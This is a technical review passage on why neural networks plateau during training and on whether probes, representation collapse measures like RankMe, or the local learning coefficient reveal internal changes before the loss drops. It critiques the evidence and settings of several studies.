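Binary addition shows why a readable carry may not lower the loss. Each output bit depends on two input bits and the carry, and is 1 when an odd number of those three bits are 1. If the network has the carry and only one input bit, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the loss stays at $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Having both input bits but no carry is hardly better, because by the tenth bit the chance of a carry is 49.9 per cent. The loss falls only when the network combines all three. Naidu and colleagues likewise suggest that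 the plateau lasts because a network can get some pieces right and still not get the answer right.

### Does the network use the quiet features?

To find out, the researchers removed a feature from the residual stream. If a probe computes $w^\top x + b$ from the vector $x$, the smallest change that leaves the probe undecided is

$$x^* = x - \frac{w^\top x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

They compared this damage with the damage from removing a random direction. In the table, "next input bit" means the bit of the first number that the network needs for the following output.

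| Task and length | Feature | Loss, intact | Loss, feature removed | Loss, random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 0.00000000075 | 0.031 | 0.00000000078 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | 0.00000000080 | 0.046 | 0.000000022 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next input bit | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000085 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next input bit | 0.00000000015 | 0.789 | 0.000035 |
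| Addition, 64 bits | Next input bit | 0.00000000080 | 0.0032 | 0.00000049 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Previous number negative | 0.0046 | 0.0143 | 0.0063 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | 0.0011 | 0.128 | 0.0046 |

Removing the carry hurt performance far more than removing a random direction, so the networks use it. Still, a loss of 0.03 is small compared with the 0.69 nats from guessing between two equally likely answers, so the networks must have kept most of their ability to add. They may hold a second copy of the carry or recompute it in a later layer.

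Removing the next input bit had no effect on 16-bit addition or multiplication, but in 32-bit addition it made the network less accurate than a coin toss. The bit is also in the prompt, so perhaps the 16-bit networks fetched it again by attention. It is also unclear whether the bit counts as a quiet feature, because Naidu and colleagues tested it with the quiet features but plotted it with the loud ones.

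The losses without ablation show that these networks had already learned their tasks, addition almost perfectly. The ablations are therefore evidence about what a trained network uses, and don't establish whether the carry that formed during the plateau helped cause the drop. Testing that would mean suppressing the carry during the plateau and checking whether this delayed the drop, much as Chen and colleagues did with syntactic attention.

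Many quiet features also became harder to read again at the largest computing budgets. The networks may have started representing the same information differently, but Naidu and colleagues did not investigate this. A researcher who probed only these networks could wrongly conclude that the features had never formed.

### Hidden symbols that appear one plateau at a time

A feature isn't always readable long before its loss drop. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar. Each sentence starts as a single root symbol, and in each of three rounds, random rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones. Only the symbols from the last round appear in the sentence. The earlier ones form a hidden tree, which is the world state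 here.

The loss went down like a staircase, and Parley could calculate the height of the steps. At first, the network used only the two tokens before the missing one. It couldn't tell whether the last three tokens shared a parent in the tree or only the last two did. With $v$ symbols, of which there were eight, and a fraction $f$ of all possible combinations allowed by the rules, here a quarter, this gives a loss of about

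$$\ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2$$

or 1.21 nats. Recognising that the last three tokens belong together removes the second term and lowers the loss to 0.69 nats. To do so, the network has to identify the parent of the three tokens before them. Lower steps require symbols that summarise longer parts of the sentence.

Parley fitted linear probes for three hidden symbols at one checkpoint from each of four stages, between steps 1,024 and 2,097,152. Each symbol was readable at the checkpoint for the stage that first required it, and the symbols became readable in the order the calculation predicted. If a symbol had formed early in the preceding plateau, as the carries seem to have done, it should have been readable at the previous checkpoint. But with only one checkpoint per stage, a short lead or lag would not be detectable.

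The difference from the addition results could come from the task. Each hidden symbol that Parley's networks learned lowered the loss on its own, whereas a carry lowers the loss only when combined with both input bits. The difference could also come from the spacing of the checkpoints, which were up to 1.8 million steps apart.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Gopalani and Hu found that networks learn partial solutions during a plateau in other tasks too, like the correct first output in the running-sum task. When adding multi-digit numbers, the network first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1. When reordering a list as instructed, it first produced the right items in the wrong order.

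The wrong outputs were repetitive. Within about 50 steps, some 80 per cent of the running-sum network's outputs matched the next one, compared with about 6 per cent in the correct answers. Repetition in the training data can't explain this, because even in a task whose correct answers never contain the same token twice in a row, the network used only a few different tokens during the plateau.

The activations also became repetitive. Gopalani and Hu measured the cosine similarity between the activation vectors at different output positions, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average, excluding the first position, rose to about 0.95 early in training, which they call representation collapse, and fell as the network improved.

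A probe may still find information in collapsed representations. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part with squared length 19 and an individual part with squared length 1, all at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between any two vectors is then 19/20, or 0.95. A linear probe can cancel the shared part with a constant and read the individual part as easily as if the shared part were absent.

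Attention also improved gradually during the same plateau. Each running sum depends on only one or two inputs, so Gopalani and Hu measured the share of total attention on the relevant positions. This share rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over training, with a clear increase between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely changing.

They then changed the attention directly. Multiplying it by 10 at the relevant positions from the start of training made the network learn faster and reduced the peak cosine similarity to about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged both the plateau and the collapse. The plateau disappeared when they took the components that determine attention from a trained network, froze them, and trained the rest from scratch. Doing the same with the trained MLP, or with the trained input embeddings and output layer, left a substantial plateau.

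In the two-number model, supplying either number in advance removes the plateau, but in the real network only supplying attention did. This may be because attention is itself a product of several learned parts, so a network with a perfect MLP still has to learn parts that depend on each other.

### Good attention is not enough by itself

An earlier study, *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024), shows the limits of attention on its own. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu trained BERT to fill in missing entries in seven-by-seven tables of numbers. Each table was the product of two smaller random ones, so the visible entries constrained the missing ones. The loss plateaued until about step 15,000 and then dropped sharply.

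At step 4,000, the network copied the visible entries and put roughly zero in the gaps. Its mean squared error on the gaps was 0.224. The entries have a variance of 2/9, or 0.222, so the network did no better than a constant guess. Its attention contributed almost nothing: forcing every head to attend equally to all positions left the error unchanged. In the final network, the same change raised the error on the gaps from 0.013 to 0.218.

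Gopalani and colleagues also transplanted the attention weights of the final network into the network from step 4,000. The error on the gaps was still 0.225. This is consistent with the running-sum result, because there the rest of the network could train with the good attention in place, while in the transplant it had no chance to adapt. Good attention removes an obstacle to learning, but the network also needs other parts that can use the information attention provides.

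The collapse also occurs in ordinary language models. Gopalani and Hu had four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, answer simple science questions at early checkpoints. Before training, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for successive output tokens was between 0.4 and 0.65, and within a few steps it rose above 0.9. In OLMo-2-7B, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. They did not intervene on attention in these models, so the evidence for a bottleneck comes from small networks.

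### The plateau before a network learns facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a plateau in a task closer to ordinary text. They wrote biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes, and trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on them. They measured the loss only on the tokens that give the attributes, and tested the network on new wordings so it could not succeed by memorising sentences.

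The network first learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then plateaued at the entropy of that distribution, the lowest loss possible without information about individual people. It began to connect names with facts only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

The plateau might occur because the network needs several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person, or because it is slow to learn the mechanism for looking them up. To distinguish these explanations, Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of a reference network at several points in its training. They then trained new networks from scratch, replacing their attention patterns throughout training with those of a saved copy. The new networks learned faster when the copy came from later in the plateau, and they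 had no plateau when it came from after the plateau.

The new networks still had to learn every fact themselves, so too little repetition of the biographies cannot fully explain the plateau. But the number of people does affect it, perhaps because a network learns where to look more slowly when each person appears less often. Making some people much more common than others shortened the plateau but slowed learning about the rest.

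The network's attention patterns also changed. When predicting an attribute, it at first attended mostly to words that indicate the attribute's type, such as "works for", but attention to the person's name increased throughout the plateau. A new network did worse when given the patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 than when given those from an untrained network, presumably because the trained patterns directed it away from the name. Zucchet and colleagues argue that until attention reaches the name, errors in predicting the attribute can't correct what the network stores there.

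The rise in attention to names is only a correlation, since a head can attend to a token without copying anything useful from it. The patching experiment is stronger evidence. But slow learning of attention cannot cause every such plateau, because a recurrent network, which carries information forward without attention, went through the same three phases. The common difficulty may be learning to bring the right information to the right position, whatever mechanism the network uses.

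If a maze network learned this slowly, a probe at the start of the path would find little during the plateau, even if the vectors for individual connections already encoded those connections well. The maze representation could therefore seem to form before the drop or with it, depending on where researchers place the probe.

### Hidden progress after the training data fit

The idea of hidden progress is older than these probing studies. In 2022, Barak and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a secret subset of input bits contained an odd number of ones. According to Naidu and colleagues, a measure computed from the weights improved steadily before performance did. A year later, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* showed how a network trained on modular addition used trigonometric identities to add, then measured how much of that mechanism was present at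 earlier checkpoints. That mechanism grew gradually while accuracy on unseen examples was still poor.

Researchers usually have to analyse a finished network before they can define such progress measures. Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all the evidence for internal changes as early warnings is similarly retrospective. World states partly avoid this problem because researchers know before training which features to look for, such as a maze's walls or the discs on a board, though not which layer or position will represent them.

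In grokking, too, the representation can change greatly while the training loss is flat. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31 and examined steps 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had chosen before the runs. The training loss varied by less than 8 per cent in this window, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92 and 98 per cent.

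They also fitted a new readout to the hidden activations at regular intervals, using only the training pairs. In every run, this readout reached 90 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs at step 6,500, while the network's own output reached that level between steps 9,631 and 11,665. The features were good enough to solve the task at least 3,000 steps before the network could, much as in the two-number model.

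In transformers, by contrast, the refitted readout reached 50 per cent accuracy later than the network itself in all 30 runs, typically by 500 to 1,200 steps. This delay doesn't prove that the representation formed late, because a linear readout fitted in one particular way may miss information that the network can already use. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an unusual training method in which the size of each update does not shrink with the gradient. This keeps the weights moving when the loss is flat, so ordinary training may produce less hidden change.

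*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports that freezing the deeper layers partway through training flattened a falling loss, and unfreezing them made a flat loss start to fall. In both cases, a measure of how well the features aligned with the task kept rising. A single trainable layer directly after the first one was enough to remove the plateau, but a single trainable layer next to the output was not. A representation can therefore develop in a similar way whether or not the loss is falling, and whether the loss falls depends on what the later layers are free to learn.

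### Does an early collapse predict a new ability?

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* makes the broadest claim that internal changes come first. Jayadev Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. The tasks ranged from copying digits to multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. Billa counted a task as acquired when accuracy reached 50 per cent and stayed there for three checkpoints.

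Billa measured how many dimensions the activations effectively used. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of activations for a set of examples (the amounts of variation along its main directions), and $\bar\sigma_i$ are the same values divided by their sum, the measure is

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \ln \bar\sigma_i\right)$$

For every task and network size, RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. For modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 in networks of all sizes, which is the value given by two equal singular values and no others. This collapse concerns variation across examples, while the one Gopalani and Hu measured concerns similarity between output positions.

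Billa reports that RankMe reached its lowest point before the network acquired the task for every hard task (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) at every size, and calls RankMe a reliable precursor. At the middle level of difficulty, however, the networks acquired these tasks between steps 2,600 and 6,900, so anything that happens by step 1,000 in every run will come first, including the end of the learning-rate warm-up at step 1,000. Most of the easy tasks had no such precursor at the larger sizes because the networks acquired them during the collapse.

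A useful precursor would also distinguish tasks the network is about to learn from tasks it isn't. The smallest network never learned the hardest multiplication problems, although its multiplication activations collapsed like the others. Among the hard tasks, the depth of the collapse did not predict which one the network would learn first.

The result also depends on measuring acquisition by accuracy. Billa repeated the comparison with the average log-probability of the correct answer tokens, which is the negative of the subset loss. The table gives the share of hard tasks in which the collapse reached its lowest point first.

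| Parameters | Before log-probability was halfway to its final value | Before it was 90% of the way | Before accuracy reached 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 33% | 100% | 89% |
| 85 million | 22% | 100% | 89% |

In the three largest networks in this comparison, the loss on most hard tasks had completed half of its improvement before the collapse reached its lowest point. Billa sets this halfway threshold aside because accuracy was then only 0 to 15 per cent, so the network could not yet do the task. That is reasonable for predicting abilities, but log-probability is the relevant measure for testing whether internal changes come before the loss moves, and on that measure the collapse usually did not come first in these networks.

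### Comparing like with like

Billa also fitted probes to predict the correct next token from the final layer. At the last checkpoint before the networks acquired each task, the probes scored between 70 and 99 per cent, while the networks gave completely correct answers at most half the time. Billa notes that the two measures differ, since the probes are scored on single tokens and the networks on whole answers.

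That difference could explain the whole gap for some tasks. On two-digit addition, where answers have two or three digits, the smallest network's probe got 75 per cent of digits right. If its errors were independent, it would get 56 per cent of two-digit answers and 42 per cent of three-digit answers entirely right. The network got 43 per cent of answers right, so the probe may have been no more accurate than the network.

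Parity is an even clearer reason for caution. The network has to spell out "ODD" or "EVEN" one letter at a time, and the first letter determines the rest. If the score averages over all the letters, a probe that guessed the first letter at random would still get six letters out of seven right, or 86 per cent. The smallest network's probe scored 87 per cent. A network that guesses also reaches 50 per cent accuracy, the threshold for acquisition, so the date at which a network acquired parity means little.

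The copying task gives better evidence of hidden learning. By the same calculation, a probe that gets 81 per cent of single tokens right should get about 35 per cent of five-digit answers right, but the smallest network got none of them right. The probe seems to have detected information that the network could not yet use. Scoring the network's own predictions token by token would give a fairer comparison for every task, and comparing the probe's loss with the network's loss would be better still.

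Billa looked for the same pattern in Pythia-2.8B, using a logical-deduction test on which the model reached 50% accuracy only at the end of training. RankMe reached its lowest point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, roughly 49,000 steps before the ability emerged. This result has the same weakness as the small-network result, because almost any change during the first thousand steps would have preceded the ability by as much.

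Intervening on the collapse could provide stronger evidence. Billa froze either the input or the output layer of the smallest network for the first 1,000 steps. In one run, the network learned the hardest addition problems 14,000 steps later with the output layer frozen and 8,000 steps earlier with the input layer frozen. With a different seed, freezing either layer delayed addition, and a larger network showed no consistent pattern, so it remains unclear whether the collapse affects when a network learns.

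## The local learning coefficient as a marker of internal change

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the loss landscape around a network's weights, whereas probes and RankMe describe its activations. The LLC measures how much room the weights have to change before the loss gets noticeably worse. Researchers can estimate it at any checkpoint without world-state labels or deciding in advance which feature to look for. If the LLC changed whenever a new representation formed, researchers could use it to detect changes that don't show up in the loss curve.

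The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which different weights can produce the same output. In the two-number model of a plateau, for example, $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$ give the same output as $a = b = 1$. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) turned Watanabe's global quantity into a local one that researchers can estimate for a particular trained network.

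### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Suppose the weights $w^*$ are at a local minimum of the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that minimum. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant, $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, and $\lambda$ is the LLC. When $m$ is 1, the logarithmic factor disappears and the volume shrinks as a plain power of $\epsilon$.

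With a single weight and a loss of $w^2$, the low-loss region runs from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its length is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. The table shows three more cases. The area in the last one includes only points where both weights lie between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Size of low-loss region | At $\epsilon = 0.01$ | At $\epsilon = 0.0001$ | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
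| $w^4$ | $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\epsilon$ | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | $4\epsilon^{1/2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$ | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 |

The low-loss region of $w_1^2 w_2^2$ is a cross, because either weight can change freely while the other is zero. The multiplicity is 2, so the area has a logarithmic factor that makes it shrink more slowly than $\epsilon^{1/2}$. In the table, cutting $\epsilon$ by a factor of 100 reduces the area by a factor of 5.9, compared with 10 for $w^2$. The factor gets closer to 10 as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

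If the loss is quadratic in $d$ independent directions, the LLC is $d/2$. A direction that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing, and a quartic one contributes 1/4. The LLC is therefore roughly half an effective parameter count. A lower value means a more degenerate solution, where the weights can change more without raising the loss much.

The LLC does not measure steepness. A loss of $1{,}000w^2$ has the same LLC as $w^2$, since the steeper curve changes only the constant $c$. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, therefore advise against picturing the LLC as the width of a valley. Two losses can also have the same curvature at a point but different LLCs. At the origin, all second derivatives of $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ and $w_1^2 w_2^4$ are zero, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

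### Estimating it with noisy sampling

Nobody can map the low-loss region of a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues use random sampling instead. Starting from the checkpoint $w^*$, they shake the weights and see how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[L_n(w)\right] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, and the expectation is over weights drawn with probability proportional to

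$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

A loss of $cw^2$ shows why this works. If $\gamma$ is negligible, the draws have variance $1/(2n\beta c)$, so the average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2 for any $c$.

To produce the draws, researchers take training steps with added noise, a method called stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t) + \gamma(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \text{noise of variance } \eta$$

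where $L_m$ is the loss on a random batch of $m$ examples.

The product $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. In theory $\beta$ should be $1/\ln n$, so $n\beta$ is about 72,000 for a million examples. A multiplier that large requires tiny sampling steps, so Hoogland and colleagues instead used $m/\ln m$, where $m$ is the batch size. For their language model, with batches of 100, this is about 22. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) also departs from the theoretical value, citing better-behaved sampling.

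The localization strength $\gamma$ pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that $\gamma$ should be set so that the sampled region is large enough to capture the volume around the minimum but small enough to exclude neighbouring minima. The other settings are the step size $\eta$ and the length and number of the chains (separate sequences of draws). Many researchers discard the early draws in each chain, known as the burn-in, because these still depend on the starting point.

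Bad settings can make the loss explode, leave the chain too short to settle, or let the chain escape to a better solution. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), some runs failed because their chains diverged. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) calibrated its settings by looking for a range in which the estimate did not depend on the step size. One calibration may not be enough for a whole training run, because Hoogland and colleagues found that settings that behave well at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints.

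Researchers can check the estimator on simple networks whose LLC they know from theory. Lau and colleagues found it accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested it on two-layer linear networks of rank $r$, whose theoretical LLC is $100r - 0.5r^2$. The fitted curve was about $87r - 0.43r^2$, which has the right shape but is about 13 per cent too low. Dating internal changes depends more on the shape of the LLC curve than on its height.

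### Why estimates are doubtful away from a minimum

The definition assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, but most checkpoints come from the middle of training, when the loss can still fall. The loss $w^2$, which has a true LLC of 0.5 at its minimum, illustrates the problem. The table gives the exact value of the estimator with $n\beta = 100$, both at the minimum and at $w = 1$, which represents a mid-training checkpoint.

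| Localization $\gamma$ | Estimate at $w = 0$ | Estimate at $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.498 | −99.5 |
| 100 | 0.333 | −88.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | −3.9 |

At $w = 1$, the draws slide towards lower loss and the estimate is negative, which is meaningless for an exponent that must be positive. Stronger localization makes the answer less absurd there, but it also ruins the estimate at the minimum. In general, a direction in which the loss has second derivative $h$ contributes

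$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

at a minimum. This is close to 1/2 only if $n\beta h$ is much larger than $\gamma$. If it is much smaller, the contribution is roughly proportional to $h$, so the estimate has turned into a measure of curvature.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are typically not local minima. Their LLC estimates were still stable throughout training once localization was strong enough, and they consider the reason an open problem. They suggest that the procedure may give the LLC of a different function, one that has a critical point at the current weights.

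Another approach replaces the training loss with a measure of how far the network's predictions diverge from those at the checkpoint. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum of this measure. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses it to measure local volume in networks far from a minimum of the loss. However, the result describes only how tightly the network's current predictions constrain its weights, regardless of whether those predictions are accurate.

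### The trade-off between loss and complexity

The theoretical reason to expect sudden changes in the LLC comes from Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It assigns a probability to every possible set and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. The probability of a region of weights depends on its free energy, whose leading terms are

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

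where $n$ is the number of examples and $L$ is the loss at the best point in the region. The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability.

The second term follows from the volume formula. After $n$ examples, weights whose loss is more than about $1/n$ above the minimum have lost most of their probability. The remaining volume is proportional to $(1/n)^\lambda$, and its negative logarithm is $\lambda \ln n$. This term penalises solutions with a high LLC because few nearby weights fit the data equally well.

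Suppose a network could learn either a simple solution or a more accurate one whose loss is 0.001 lower and whose LLC is 10 higher. For the more accurate solution, the first term is smaller by $0.001n$ and the second is larger by $10\ln n$.

| Examples $n$ | Saving from lower loss | Cost of higher LLC | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 | 108 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115 | Simple |
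| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | About equal |
| 150,000 | 150 | 119 | Accurate |

The odds between the solutions are $e$ raised to the difference in free energy, so the switch is abrupt. If the smaller terms in the formula cancel, the accurate solution's probability rises from 1 to 99 per cent between about 112,000 and 122,000 examples. The loss at the favoured solution falls by only 0.001 nats during the switch, which would be easy to miss on a training curve, while the LLC jumps by 10.

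In the table, $n$ is the number of training examples, and training steps cannot be substituted for it. The Bayesian learner compares all solutions at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and can stay near a worse solution. In grokking, for example, the training set is fixed, so $n$ never changes, and the formula gives the same ranking of solutions before and after the network generalises. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the theory only to identify which solution is statistically preferred, and treats the timing of the switch as a matter of training dynamics.

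Researchers who apply the theory to training mostly treat it as a source of hypotheses. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) models the optimiser's path as an idealised Bayesian process, derives predictions about stages of learning, and tests them in networks trained the ordinary way. The analogy has some support in very small networks. Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier experiments on small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their inputs. Under both Bayesian learning and gradient descent, these networks switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly when they did.

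### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC while training two transformers. One was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression in context. Each of its inputs contained several pairs $(x, y)$ related by a hidden set of coefficients, plus noise, and the network had to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier pairs.

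The researchers smoothed each LLC curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a stage boundary wherever the curve turned or briefly levelled off. They looked for changes in structure or behaviour that could explain the stages only after setting these boundaries. In the table, LM stands for the language model and LR for the linear-regression model.

| Stage | Steps | Main change found |
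|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | None found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs |
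| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the last normalisation layer go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | After 320,000 | None found |

The LLC marked several stage boundaries that were not visible in the loss. In the regression model, the ends of LR1 and LR2 were clear in the loss, but the later boundaries were not. None of the language model's boundaries stood out in its loss curve, including those around the formation of induction heads. This is a little surprising, because Olsson and colleagues saw a bump in their loss curves when induction heads formed. But a boundary marks the beginning or end of a stage, so a change of slope in the middle of a stage would not line up with a boundary.

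During LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same directions in the residual stream before any measurable change appeared in the attention patterns or outputs associated with induction. However, the LLC did not isolate this change, because the model also learned positions and common sequences in that stage.

A rise or fall in the LLC is also hard to interpret. The LLC fell in LM3, just as the previous-token heads were starting to form, although one might expect it to rise as a network adds structure. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads could be responsible. The falls in LR3 and LR4 are easier to explain, because once many normalisation weights are zero, the output no longer depends on many of the network's other weights. The free-energy formula allows the LLC to fall at constant loss, since this lowers $F$,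 but the researchers say that a full theory of such stages is missing.

The stages were fairly repeatable. With five seeds, the regression model went through the same five stages every time. The language model always showed LM1 to LM4, but in three of the five runs the last stage split into further stages. Curvature was much less informative. In the regression model, measures based on second derivatives revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages.

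The link between stages and structures is weaker evidence than it might appear from the table. The stages cover all of training, so any change will fall inside one of them. Hoogland and colleagues chose what to measure after dividing the run into stages, and they did not estimate how often unrelated measurements would fit the stages equally well. The stage boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing and the cut-off for counting a stretch as flat. The researchers describe their findings as two case studies and leave testing for a causal connection to future work.

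### The LLC during grokking

Grokking is a natural test for the LLC because the training loss is already low when the network starts to generalise. Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with squared activations on addition modulo 53, using 100 seeds. Accuracy on the training pairs reached its maximum almost at once. Although they estimated the LLC from the training pairs alone, it closely followed the loss on unseen pairs, climbing to a peak and then falling as accuracy on those pairs rose sharply.

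The LLC therefore revealed a change that training accuracy did not, but it was no better at this than curvature. The trace of the matrix of second derivatives, a standard measure of average curvature, rose and fell with the LLC until the network had generalised. After that, the LLC kept falling while the trace began to rise. The LLC peaked before generalisation took off, but the published curves are averaged over seeds, so they do not show how much earlier the peak came in any single run.

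Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall in the LLC as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler generalising one, but their formulas, as they stand, do not explain the fall. For a network with $K$ hidden neurons learning addition modulo $p$, they put the LLC of the memorising solution at no more than $pK/2$ and the typical LLC of the generalising solution at $K(3p-1)/2$. With 1,024 neurons and $p = 53$, that is at most 27,136 for memorising and typically 80,896 for generalising, which implies a rise. The two values are not strictly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen. The generalising value would also be lower if the trained network used fewer distinct neurons than it has, which the researchers acknowledge is possible.

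Lakkapragada asked whether singular learning theory can predict how long grokking takes. The hypothesis is based on an analogy with chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on energy. It relates the time to grok to the change in free energy between the memorising and generalising networks. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The logarithm of the time to grok varied with the change in free energy in the direction Lakkapragada expected, but the fit explained little of the variation.

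One reason may be that reaction rates in chemistry depend on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference in energy between them. Lakkapragada suggests estimating such barriers as a next step. A second experiment, with 60 tiny networks that learn to pack several features into a few dimensions, was inconclusive because the line sloped up or down depending on how Lakkapragada smoothed the loss curve to detect transitions. Lakkapragada did not test in either experiment whether the LLC changed before the behaviour did.

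### A negative result and its settings

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa concludes that the LLC tracks transitions but doesn't predict them. Estimated at checkpoints of the smallest network, the LLC peaked at about step 400 and then declined continuously, with no discrete event before the network learned a task. Billa instead promotes RankMe as an early sign of new abilities.

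This result depends heavily on what counts as an event. For RankMe, Billa counted the lowest point of the curve. If the LLC's peak at step 400 were counted in the same way, the LLC would also have a perfect score, because the smallest network learned all eight of its hard combinations of task and difficulty between steps 1,600 and 16,000. Hoogland and colleagues' method would also make the peak a stage boundary. But the peak would be a weak forecast because, like RankMe's low point, it comes so early in training. The paper's descriptions of the curve are also hard to reconcile. In the main text, the LLC declines after step 400, but in the caption to a plot for modular arithmetic, it rises along with accuracy, which reached 50 per cent thousands of steps later.

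The sampling settings are another reason for doubt. Billa says they follow the recommendations of Lau and colleagues, whose estimator uses $\beta = 1/\ln n$, but Billa used $\beta = 1$. The localization was also far stronger than in the other studies.

| Study | Localization $\gamma$ | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | 100 | 200 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression model | About 67 | 5,000 |
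| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 0.01 | 4,000 |
| Lakkapragada, modular addition | 5 | 500 |
| *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* | 10,000 | 500 |

With $\gamma$ at 10,000, the pull towards the checkpoint limits the typical movement of each weight to about $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, or 0.01, compared with 0.1 when $\gamma$ is 100. By the formula for a single direction, $n\beta h$ has to reach 10,000 before the direction contributes half of what it should. The estimates may therefore have reflected curvature more than degeneracy. Billa found that repeated estimates at three checkpoints varied by less than 5 per cent, but strong localization tends to make estimates repeatable whether or not they are right.

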